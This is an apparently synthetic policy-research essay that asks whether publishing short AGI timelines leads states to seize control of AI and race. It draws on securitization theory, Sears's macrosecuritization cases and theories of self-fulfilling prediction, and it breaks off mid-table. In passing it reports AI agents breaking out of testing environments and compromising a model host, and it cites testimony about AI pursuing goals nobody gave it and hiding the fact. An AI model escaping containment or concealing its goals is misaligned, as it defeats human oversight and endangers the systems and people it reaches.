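# Do Warnings of Imminent AGI Lead States to Take Control of AI and Race Faster?

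## What is the claim, and what would show it to be true?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Many researchers now expect it within a decade, some within a year or two, and a few say it is already here. Those who expect it soonest often publish their forecasts as warnings, hoping that governments or companies will act on them.

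The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, issued one such warning on November 10, 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027 unless there is a substantial, deliberate slowdown. They called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They also said that if a company trains such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the finished model.

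A security official could take a warning of imminent AGI as a reason to stop, or as a reason to put the laboratories under guard and finish before China does. Critics of such warnings worry about the second reaction. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal, recommending "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

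The claim is that publicising forecasts of imminent AGI is itself dangerous, because it makes states more likely to take control of AI and to build it faster and less carefully than they otherwise would.

Two similar arguments are easy to confuse with this one. In the essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025), Leicht argued that confident talk of the security services taking over AI could bring the takeover about, because companies and policy organisations start preparing for a future they regard as settled. The harmful prediction in that argument is that the state will step in, and the date of AGI hardly matters. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) makes a similar argument about the story that the United States and China are racing. Someone could believe that story and still think AGI is thirty years away, so evidence that talk of a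 race does harm is not by itself evidence against publishing short timelines.

### Terms

*Short timelines* are forecasts that AGI will arrive within a few years. *Racing* means developing AI faster and less safely to reach AGI before a rival. A country that merely spends a lot on AI is not racing in this sense.

*Emergency control* means state measures that take decisions about AI development out of ordinary commercial and legislative channels, such as a secret government project or the seizure of a company. Such control comes in degrees. Leicht describes a scale that runs from the Manhattan Project and aircraft carriers, through energy production, to computers and the internet, where private firms still make most of the decisions. Scholars use the term *securitization* for moving an issue from ordinary politics to emergency treatment.

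A *security dilemma* arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. AI lends itself to this. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead. The supposed power of AGI also makes each side nervous, because a government that hopes to gain it will fear a rival having it. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes officials who believe that the first nation to reach AGI might be able to disable an adversary's nuclear arsenal.

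AGI is the loosest of these terms. Rendall and colleagues set the threshold at the level of the most competent humans, rather than merely skilled ones. Asia Times has complained that American lawmakers invoke AGI to justify massive investments although researchers cannot agree on what it is. This matters for the claim because an official may misunderstand which threshold a forecaster is warning about.

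### Who expects AGI soon

The November update forecasts two kinds of system, neither of which it calls AGI. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", which roughly means AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human team in the world and no AI. All the authors now think this will likely arrive in 2027. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is more than AGI requires. They put the chance of this arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

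The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this the forecasters infer a 1.7-times speed-up from AI, which is about five months ahead of the schedule in their best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Less than three months before the update, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The model had failed, and they were not sure why. Their various ways of extending the trend give dates for the AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028.

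Their estimates change quickly. On September 30 the project's leader had given senators a slower forecast, guessing that there was an even chance companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

Others are more sceptical. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 a probability of about 6%. That post predates the METR estimate and concerns an earlier deadline, so it doesn't directly contradict the November update. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, though forecasts have since moved much earlier.

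The claim can hold even if the forecasts are wrong, since a false alarm can also prompt a government to act. If the forecasts are right, though, startling AI systems will appear at about the same time as the warnings, and it will be hard to tell which of the two a government reacted to.

### The four links

For a published forecast to end in a race between states, four things have to happen:

1. Officials hear the warning and believe it.
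2. They see a rival state, and not only the machine, as the danger.
3. The state takes exceptional measures.
4. Those measures, or a rival's answer to them, speed up development.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. All four then happen about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so showing that one step is likely does little to show that the whole sequence is. But a 24% chance would still be enough to worry about if the result were a reckless race to AGI.

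Belief in the warnings is the step in the argument that parts of the Trump administration have most openly rejected. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), David Sacks, another of the president's advisers, suggested that fears of harm from AI were overblown, saying, "I think this is becoming a panic." Both men had heard the warnings but were not persuaded. The style of the warnings may also make them harder to believe. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* likens some of the rhetoric to religious prophecy of the end times, and many officials will discount anything that sounds like that.

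An official can believe the warning without thinking of China. Kokotajlo's spoken testimony never mentioned it. He described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the danger was AI that pursues goals nobody gave it and hides the fact. By then OpenAI was asking for someone to slow the race, as Curi, Mills and Fried reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But it is easy to go from fearing AI to fearing a rival who builds it first, and people have done so before. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how concern in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI turned into concern about China getting to AGI first. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a US military journal, argues in a single sentence that AGI may come within a decade, so the "Free World" must win the race to it while also averting the existential risks. An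 article is not a policy, but this one suggests that the inference comes easily to people with military training.

Officials can also believe the warning, fear the rival and do nothing unusual. Irwin reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) that in early September 2026, amid a run of disclosures about AI agents escaping control, the Senate was on recess and lawmakers were focused on other matters. Leicht offers more durable reasons for inaction. Private investors already pay for AI, whereas the atomic bomb might never have existed without government money. A takeover would also be expensive and would offend the free-market technologists in the president's coalition. Leicht does not think these obstacles are binding, and allows that an external shock could overcome them.

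Finally, a state may take control of AI to slow it down. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). The ban would be permanent, and a new Cabinet-level department would police the industry, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). These controls are as severe as emergency measures, but the bill would go through Congress as ordinary legislation. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should own the companies because oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. A government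 frightened by AI can also talk to its rival. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would propose a warning system for AI incidents with China, as Stan reported in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (2026).

State control might also slow AI by accident. Leicht expects that a takeover could scare off venture capital and hamper the competition that has kept American companies ahead. Yet a clumsy, secretive national project could still alarm a foreign government into hurrying, because outsiders would see its secrecy but not its clumsiness. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is evidently racing to superintelligence now, but they think it may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. American analysts have not settled how far China is pursuing AGI at all, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, devoted part of an August report to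 the question.

A state can race to develop AI without taking control of it. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration announced a race for global dominance and proposed to win it largely by removing regulation. Treating every sign of racing as a sign of state control would therefore greatly overstate the evidence for the claim.

### Why it is hard to prove

Governments have other reasons to act, so even if all four links held, the claim would also require that the state would have raced less without the warning.

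States may be reacting to what AI systems demonstrably do rather than to warnings of AGI. Two stories that International Business Times published on September 10, 2026 show why the two causes are hard to separate. *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) covered a Senate investigation of OpenAI, prompted by AI agents that had broken out of their testing environments in July and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026) covered lawmakers' demands for action after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. Congress therefore had both an incident and a warning to react to at the same time. Forecasters also combine the two. Kokotajlo told senators that the roughly thousand agents in the Hugging Face attack were a small preview of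 the swarms to come.

Commercial lobbying could produce the same policies. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, argues that industry and national security figures use the race with China to fend off regulation and win state support. Leicht adds that established developers would gain from a security-cleared market that newcomers cannot enter. This explanation overlaps with the claim because some of the lobbying consists of AGI warnings. Transformer reports that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in a widely read 2024 essay that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI, and soon afterwards launched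 a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. He may well have believed everything he wrote, but it is still unclear whether the essay should count as a forecast or as business promotion.

Rivalry between the United States and China could also explain a race. American fears of losing an AI race go back to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The two countries already compete over trade and weapons, and they would probably compete over AI regardless of forecasts about AGI.

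### What would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation leads one to expect something different in the historical record.

| If the main cause is... | Officials would cite... | They would act... | The most telling case would be... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of imminent AGI | Forecasts and dates | After a prominent forecast, before any matching capability | A state that acts on a warning when no such system exists |
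| What AI systems do | Incidents and test results | After an incident or demonstration | A state that acts on a capability nobody had warned about |
| Commercial lobbying | Red tape, jobs, competitiveness | When contracts or bills are pending | Measures that follow companies' requests and ignore forecasts |
| Existing rivalry | The rival's plans and spending | Before short timelines become influential | Officials who race while rejecting imminent AGI |

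The reasons officials cite are the easiest of these to check and the least reliable. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. An official who gives a speech about China may therefore be worried about AGI, or about something else. Private memos or testimony from former officials would be better evidence.

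Dates are harder to fake, but they can also mislead. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Transformer, concern about AGI partly drove the policy, and the people behind it included Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. But the same article says short timelines became popular in policy circles only after ChatGPT, so a chronology of public debate would suggest that the forecasts played no part in the controls. Such a chronology misses the few well-placed people who can act on an idea long before it is popular.

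The Trump administration comes close to the case in the table's last row. Several of its senior advisers rejected imminent AGI and it kept racing, so belief in short timelines cannot be necessary for a race. But that belief may affect how a state races. Biden officials who feared that China would reach AGI first tried to cut off its supply of chips, while Sacks preferred that the whole world, including China, use American chips. Even this comparison is hard to interpret, because the two administrations also listened to different companies.

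Since 2022, warnings about AI and advances in its capabilities have mostly come together, so few cases show how states respond to one without the other. Older technologies provide clearer cases. Physicists, for example, warned governments about an atomic bomb years before anyone could build one.

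## How does a warning become a matter of national security?

Securitization theory, which a group of scholars in Copenhagen began to develop in the late 1980s, is the best-known account of this process. Ole Wæver coined the term, and Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. The Copenhagen School, as the group became known, asked how people come to see something as a threat to survival. Most earlier security scholars had taken threats as given and studied how states use force against them.

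The size of a danger does not explain why governments treat it as a matter of national security. Between 1994 and 2004, terrorists killed an average of about 5,300 people a year worldwide, while road accidents killed about 150,000 a year in just 56 countries. Yet governments adopted extraordinary measures against terrorism and dealt with road safety through ordinary law.

### The Copenhagen account

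In the 1998 version, an issue becomes a security matter in four steps:

1. A speaker with some authority says that something threatens the survival of a *referent object*, meaning whatever needs protection. This is usually a state or nation.
2. The speaker says that time is short, and proposes a way out that involves breaking the normal rules of politics.
3. An audience accepts or rejects the argument.
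4. If the audience accepts it, the authorities gain new freedom. They may withhold information, claim money, suspend civil liberties or launch military operations.

The first two steps make up a *securitizing move*, an attempt to make an issue a matter of national security. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2028 doesn't qualify, because it describes no threat and includes no demand. Adding that AGI may destroy the country makes it a securitizing move, but the move changes nothing until the relevant audience accepts it.

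A warning is more likely to persuade an audience that respects the speaker and already thinks of similar things as dangerous. It also helps if the warning describes a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way to escape. Many AGI warnings do well on all these counts. Some come from people who helped build AI systems, and the warnings often compare AI to nuclear weapons.

A short timeline also supplies the deadline. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, reports that Buzan and his colleagues thought attempts to securitize the environment usually led only to ordinary political debate, because "most of the threats are too distant". A forecast of AGI in 2027 removes that obstacle. This is probably the best theoretical reason to think short timelines are more dangerous than vague talk about powerful AI.

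Securitization theorists take no position on whether a threat is real, so calling an AGI warning a securitizing move does not mean it is false or exaggerated. Wæver was still wary of such moves, because rulers can use them to gain control over an issue. The Copenhagen scholars generally preferred *desecuritization*, which means returning an issue to ordinary bargaining. Someone who thinks AGI could kill everyone within three years may reasonably disagree with that preference.

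### Audiences, circumstances and routines

The 1998 book covers the audience only briefly, and later scholars have tried to explain its role. Thierry Balzacq argued that a speaker's words are not enough, because how listeners interpret them depends on the listeners' own past experience and on current events. The same warning can therefore be received differently in different places. When avian flu spread in Asia, Vietnam's centralised government met little resistance in presenting it as a threat, while in Indonesia, where local authorities have more power, national leaders struggled to do the same. Russian officials at first dismissed warnings about HIV/AIDS as a Western construction.

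A speaker may also face several audiences at once. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public to support invading Iraq, but he won the vote in Parliament and Britain invaded. For AGI, the decisive audience is the few people who can sign an order or approve a budget, so opinion polls about AI are weak evidence of whether warnings have worked. The American chip controls of 2022 show how small this group can be, since officials worried about AGI helped shape them before ChatGPT existed.

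Computer security is a fairly close precedent for AI. Americans heard many warnings about attacks on computer networks during the 1990s, but very few people called for extraordinary measures until the Bush administration took office in 2001. Such measures remained rare even after the September 11 attacks increased alarm. *'Securitization' revisited* discusses the work of Dunn Cavelty, who judged this a failed securitization and attributed the failure to private companies' role in protecting the infrastructure. Private companies also build the most advanced AI, and they could be just as hard to displace.

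A second group of critics, sometimes called the Paris School, thinks the Copenhagen account overemphasizes speeches. Didier Bigo argued that migration became a security matter in Europe partly through the daily work of police, border guards and intelligence officers, who profile populations and assess risks. This can happen without anyone declaring an emergency. Basaran found that governments often use ordinary laws to create seemingly exceptional arrangements, such as waiting zones inside airports.

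AI could become a security matter in the same way, as security clearances, export licences and classified tests slowly move decisions out of public view. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes the growing involvement of the US Department of Homeland Security, including its office for countering weapons of mass destruction. Someone looking only for a new Manhattan Project would miss these changes. But gradual bureaucratic change is hard to attribute to a forecast, and it need not make anyone build AI faster.

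### Threats and risks

Not every warning of danger calls for emergency measures. Olaf Corry, who studied climate policy, distinguished threats, which will cause harm directly, from risks, which are conditions that might lead to harm later. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells apply a version of this distinction to AI, and the American examples below roughly illustrate it.

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
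|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | A direct danger to something's survival | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that people can manage |
| What the state does | Acts in secret and suspends normal rules | Takes precautions and adds safety margins | Weighs the problem against other goals |
| Example | The 2024 proposal for an AGI "Manhattan Project" | President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI | A 2024 State Department statement on AI and development |

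A forecaster who wants companies to test their models and report the results can argue for this in the language of risk, without naming an enemy or calling for any rules to be suspended. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour this approach because they think it makes international cooperation easier. They admit that it may also make insecurity seem permanent, because a threat can pass but people can always find another risk.

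A very short timeline also makes it harder to keep discussing AGI in terms of risk. Precautions and safety margins take years to design and put into law. If officials believe that AGI is eighteen months away, they may conclude that there is no time for them, even if these measures are all the forecaster asked for.

### How to tell whether a warning has succeeded

The theory is weakest at the step where the audience accepts the argument. Buzan and his co-authors required only that the argument gain enough "resonance" for emergency measures to become legitimate, and did not explain how to measure it. Scholars have therefore drawn opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Most scholars of European migration policy think that the European Union has securitized migration, but Boswell finds that European politicians seldom linked migration to terrorism in public after 2001. Studies of securitization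 also concentrate on successful cases, which makes warnings look more powerful than they are.

Scholars have also not settled what the audience has to accept, according to *‘Securitization’ revisited*. A warning usually describes a problem and proposes a solution, and the audience may need to agree with one or both. This matters for AGI because critics of publicising short timelines fear that officials will accept that AGI is near but reject the proposed solution, such as a pause. Asking only whether the warning "succeeded" would obscure that outcome.

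Scholars have proposed alternative tests for whether an issue has been securitized. Jackson suggested looking for a change in policy, though policies change by degrees and for many reasons. Eriksson counted an issue as securitized once it was on the political agenda, a low standard that AI met years ago. Floyd (2015), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, objected to requiring that a state adopt extraordinary measures and to having scholars set the criterion for success. One way to meet both objections would be to ask whether officials changed what they were doing and gave the threat as their reason.

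Other scholars recommend process tracing, which means following a decision step by step to find out what caused it. This is slow, but it avoids a circular argument. If the only evidence that officials believed a warning is that they later took emergency measures, an investigator cannot use that belief to explain the measures. The investigator needs separate evidence of the belief, such as a memo written before the decision.

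### Protecting humanity or protecting the nation

Many warnings about AGI describe a danger to everyone, but the audience that can act on them is national governments. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*, use the term *macrosecuritization* for securitization in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state, such as a civilisation or humanity. They expected it to be less common than the national kind, because states and similar groups easily come to see one another as threats, whereas someone who speaks for humanity has no world government to persuade and struggles to find an audience.

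Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, made the most direct attempt to explain why states fail to act on threats to humanity. The memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract of his doctoral dissertation, which examined three cases in detail: the attempt to place atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI from 2014 onwards. He counted a case as a failure if someone with a credible claim to speak on the issue warned of a threat to humanity and proposed extraordinary action, but states did not do enough to reduce or remove the danger.

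According to Sears, great powers choose between two ways of seeing such a threat. They may think that humanity needs protection from the technology, or that the nation needs protection from its rivals. Which view prevails depends on three conditions:

- the stability of the balance of power;
- the power and interests of the domestic groups trying to persuade the state;
- what political leaders believe about the threat.

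Macrosecuritization fails when these conditions lead governments to fear a rival more than they fear the technology.

Sears also classified a longer list of ten attempts. The great powers at least partly agreed to act on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole. They failed to agree on the other six, which were international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI. In those six cases the national view prevailed, or at least the wider one did not.

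### How much the Sears study shows

This is thin evidence for a general law. Three detailed cases cannot separate the effects of three conditions. If each condition can be either favourable or unfavourable, there are eight possible combinations, and Sears observed at most three. The longer list adds less evidence than its length suggests because its entries overlap, with four concerning nuclear weapons and two concerning the climate. The AI case was also still unfolding when Sears wrote.

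The classification is also disputable. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to Sears's work, Belfield (2023) asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, given that the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme ever. If it does not, all three detailed cases are failures, and failures alone cannot show what makes other attempts succeed. Belfield also suggested that the control of anti-ballistic missiles was an excellent example of agreement between great powers. Counting it would improve the overall record.

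National framing may be a symptom of rivalry. Two governments that already distrust each other will tend to describe a new technology in national terms, and they will also find it hard to agree on controls. National framing would then accompany failure to agree even if it did nothing to cause it. Sears includes the balance of power among the three conditions, which suggests that framing is at least partly a result of something else.

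Rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States and the Soviet Union were also rivals when they agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention. But that case also fits poorly with Sears's account. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states dismantled their biological weapons programmes because they judged this to be good for their own security, and only then negotiated the convention. The United States wanted to reduce the risk that such weapons would spread to its adversaries. The success among the detailed cases may therefore be largely due to national framing.

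In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) similarly argues that efforts to protect humanity from nuclear weapons will fail unless states see them as serving their own national security. The same could be true of AI. If the United States made AI companies guard their models more closely to keep them from China, the models would also be harder for terrorists to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use this example to argue that what a state chooses to protect matters less than how it describes the threat and which measures it takes.

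*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's explanation of the failures but puts more weight on early disagreement about the danger. According to the author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, President Truman was only half persuaded that the atomic bomb called for extraordinary measures, and Stalin apparently never considered the idea. By the time people widely recognised the danger, societies had organised themselves around the weapons and found them difficult to give up. If this explanation is right, early and convincing warnings about AGI would be valuable because they would come before governments depended on it.

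In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) find the existing explanations of these failures unconvincing and ad hoc. They propose to look instead at how talk of extinction affects people's sense of time.

Sears's work supports the modest generalisation that great powers seldom act together against a common danger when they fear each other more than the danger. But Sears was explaining why states ignore requests to protect humanity. The critics of short timelines need to show that such requests make states fear each other more, and the ten cases do not establish that.

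### Could protecting humanity also be dangerous?

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that forecasters could make their warnings safe by talking about humanity instead of the nation. Someone has to decide what counts as humanity's interest and how to protect it, and powerful states are likely to do the deciding. They warn that the result could be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", and note that states have already justified wars and interventions as protecting human life.

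Hobson and Corry are especially worried about combining the language of security with the language of risk. Security language justifies exceptional measures, and risk language extends them to dangers that are distant and uncertain. A government that used both could claim almost unlimited powers for an unlimited time. Their main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to surveillance of the whole planet to stop anyone from using a catastrophic technology.

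Their argument is mostly conceptual, and they do not describe a case in which a warning of human extinction gave a state such powers. The argument also concerns a different harm from racing. An international agency that could inspect every large data centre might be oppressive and still slow AI down. The risk of oppression should worry people who call for a global halt, but it does not make a race more likely.

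### What American texts about AI contain

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells provide some evidence of how Americans talk about AI. They collected 25 "speech acts", such as reports, orders, statements and articles, from government bodies, technical and scientific experts, and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "threat" or "regulation", and counted how often each code occurred and which ones occurred together.

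"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" (1,135), "control" (659), "militarization" (575) and "regulation" (457). "Threat" was used 383 times and "adversary" 255 times. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times, but with "threat" only 7 times and with "adversary" only once. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times. This fits the idea that talking about threats leads to different policies than talking about risks.

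The totals are less informative than they look. The researchers searched government websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so "security" and "risk" were likely to come first. Long documents also contribute more passages than short ones. One report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times.

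Comparisons between documents avoid some of these problems. In the commission's report, "militarization" made up 10.67% of all codes and "regulation" 3.34%. In Biden's executive order, the proportions were 1.60% and 20.32%. A report by the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for lawmakers, had the most military emphasis of the three, with "militarization" at 43.7%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the differences mainly to the institutions' responsibilities. They also considered whether the party in power mattered. Texts from President Trump's first term tended to use more threat language, though one of his orders, from 2020, leaned towards the language of risk, and there were too few documents to tell.

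If institutions matter this much, a state's response to an AGI warning may depend on which office receives it. A defence agency is more likely than a regulator to ask what the adversary is doing. Forecasters have little control over which office that is once their work is public.

Most scientific and technical speakers described AI as a danger to humanity and called for international action. In statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" but recommended research and international governance, with no emergency powers. Government texts, even the milder ones, focused more on the security of the United States. So a warning about humanity may well become a warning about the nation as it passes from scientists to officials. The study cannot show this happening, because Ulloa Ruiz and Bas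 Graells did not trace any particular warning from one group to the other. Many of their texts are also about AI in general, not the imminent arrival of AGI.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, differs from the other technical texts in treating AGI mainly as a matter of national security. It argues that AGI by 2027 is plausible and that AI could then take over AI research, producing superintelligence soon afterwards. It also argues that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner therefore expects the US government to take charge of development in a programme he calls "the Project".

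Aschenbrenner sums up his position, "AGI realism", in three principles: the nation's security depends on superintelligence, the United States must stay ahead, and it must not botch the development. He worries most that China or another adversary will steal a model capable of automating AI research just before progress explodes. He says little about pausing, which he dismisses as "clearly not the way".

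Critics of the essay have used securitization theory to argue that it is dangerous. They count 31 uses of "national security" and only 6 of "humanity". The word "existential" appears 7 times. Three of these refer to an "existential race" with China, and only one clearly refers to the danger AGI poses to humanity. On this reading, the thing to be protected (the "referent object") is the United States, or at most the free world, and the main threat is China.

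The critics' reading is hard to dispute, because the three principles support it even without the word counts, which are a crude way to read an essay. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also classify the essay as national and threat-based, though it has a chapter on the difficulty of controlling AI that is smarter than its makers.

The critics also say Aschenbrenner's argument is circular. He says that the United States cannot pause because it is in a race, and then uses the impossibility of pausing to justify racing. They add that if AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence, a rival might attack before the Project was finished. The same prospect could also make both governments more willing to negotiate, since neither could be sure of winning.

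By contrast, the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, presents AI itself as the danger to humanity. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The one-sentence statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It mentions no rival, but it also proposes no remedy, so officials have to supply one. The comparison with nuclear war gives them little guidance, because governments responded to nuclear weapons both by signing treaties and by building thousands of warheads.

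These two texts differ in too many ways to show the effect of a short timeline alone. Aschenbrenner's essay has an early date, a foreign enemy and a government project, and the statement has none of these. Kokotajlo's spoken testimony to senators in 2026 is more helpful because it gave an early date and never mentioned China. So a forecaster can warn that AGI is close without presenting it as a contest between nations, although the senators could still have thought of China on their own.

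Aschenbrenner presents the Project largely as a prediction. The critics reply that the government is unlikely to start such a programme unless people like Aschenbrenner persuade it to, so the essay would help cause what it predicts. They also suggest that AGI might be so expensive that only a state could pay for it, in which case persuading the state would bring AGI closer. That part of their argument has become less convincing because private investors have kept funding AI development. The rest depends on whether publishing a forecast can change the chance that it comes true.

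## How can a forecast change what it forecasts?

The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, explained the idea with an invented bank. In 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the depositors' belief in the rumour makes it true.

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the belief come true. People can respond to predictions about themselves, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. Merton also described two nations that believe war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, both build up arms, and their expectation of war helps cause it.

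In a footnote, Merton called the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy a "suicidal prophecy", which scholars now usually call self-defeating. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the everyday example of traffic forecasts. If an app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it. People who warn about AGI in the hope of a pause want their forecasts to be self-defeating, but their critics fear they will be self-fulfilling.

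### Degrees of influence

Philosophers of science took up Merton's idea under the name "reflexive predictions". Roger Buck opened the debate in 1963, and in 1973 George Romanos proposed the definition that most others in the debate accepted. On this definition, a prediction is reflexive if the way someone words and spreads it helps make it true or false.

Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, found Romanos's definition too narrow, because Romanos meant that publication had to be enough to settle the outcome. Suppose that Smith leads Jones by nine votes in an election, and that ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. An analyst predicts on television that Jones will win, which leads 18 people who had not planned to vote to turn out for Jones. Jones's chance of winning rises from less than 0.1% to more than 99.9%. Romanos's definition excludes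 this case because Smith could still win if all ten coins favoured Smith.

Kopec therefore distinguishes a strong form of influence from a weak one. O is the predicted event, D is publishing the prediction, and ~D is not publishing it. Pr(O|D) is the probability of the event given that the prediction is published.

- A prediction is *strongly self-fulfilling* if the event must happen with publication and cannot happen without it: Pr(O|D) = 1 and Pr(O|~D) = 0.
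- It is *weakly self-fulfilling* if publication makes the event more probable: Pr(O|D) > Pr(O|~D).
- It is *weakly self-defeating* if publication makes the event less probable: Pr(O|D) < Pr(O|~D).

Only the weak forms are realistic for AGI, since no forecast could guarantee that engineers will succeed.

Even the weak definition misses some cases. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) discusses experiments from 1981 that tested an economic prediction that people would contribute nothing to a shared fund. Most groups contributed 40 to 60% of their resources, but economics graduate students gave only about 20%. Perhaps selfish people choose to study economics. But if learning the theory made the students more selfish, Lowe would call the prediction self-fulfilling because it moved their behaviour closer to what it forecast, even though a contribution of exactly zero remained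 very unlikely.

A forecast can change the date of an event and still get the date wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI would arrive in 2034 if nobody published a forecast. Someone forecasts 2029, investors respond with more money, and AGI arrives in 2032. The forecast was partly self-fulfilling because it moved the date closer to 2029, but it was still wrong by three years. If governments instead respond to the same forecast by slowing development, and AGI arrives in 2036, the forecast was self-defeating and wrong by seven years. A forecast meant as a warning to slow development would therefore look less accurate if it worked than if it sped development up.

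### Would an early AGI prove the forecasters right?

Merton complained that the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along. Kopec shows that the prophet may sometimes be justified in doing so. In his example, three voters, A, B and C, choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst hypothesizes that A will vote for X and therefore predicts that X will win.

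If the analyst says nothing, all three voters toss coins. When A votes for X, X loses only if both B and C vote for Y, so X has a 3/4 chance of winning. When A votes for Y, X needs both of the other votes and has a 1/4 chance. A victory for X is therefore three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. This *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly the victory supports the hypothesis. A ratio of 1 means the victory is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means it counts against the hypothesis.

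Kopec then imagines that the analyst announces the prediction over a loudspeaker, and considers different reactions.

| Reaction to the announcement | X's chance if the hypothesis is true | X's chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| B votes for X regardless | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
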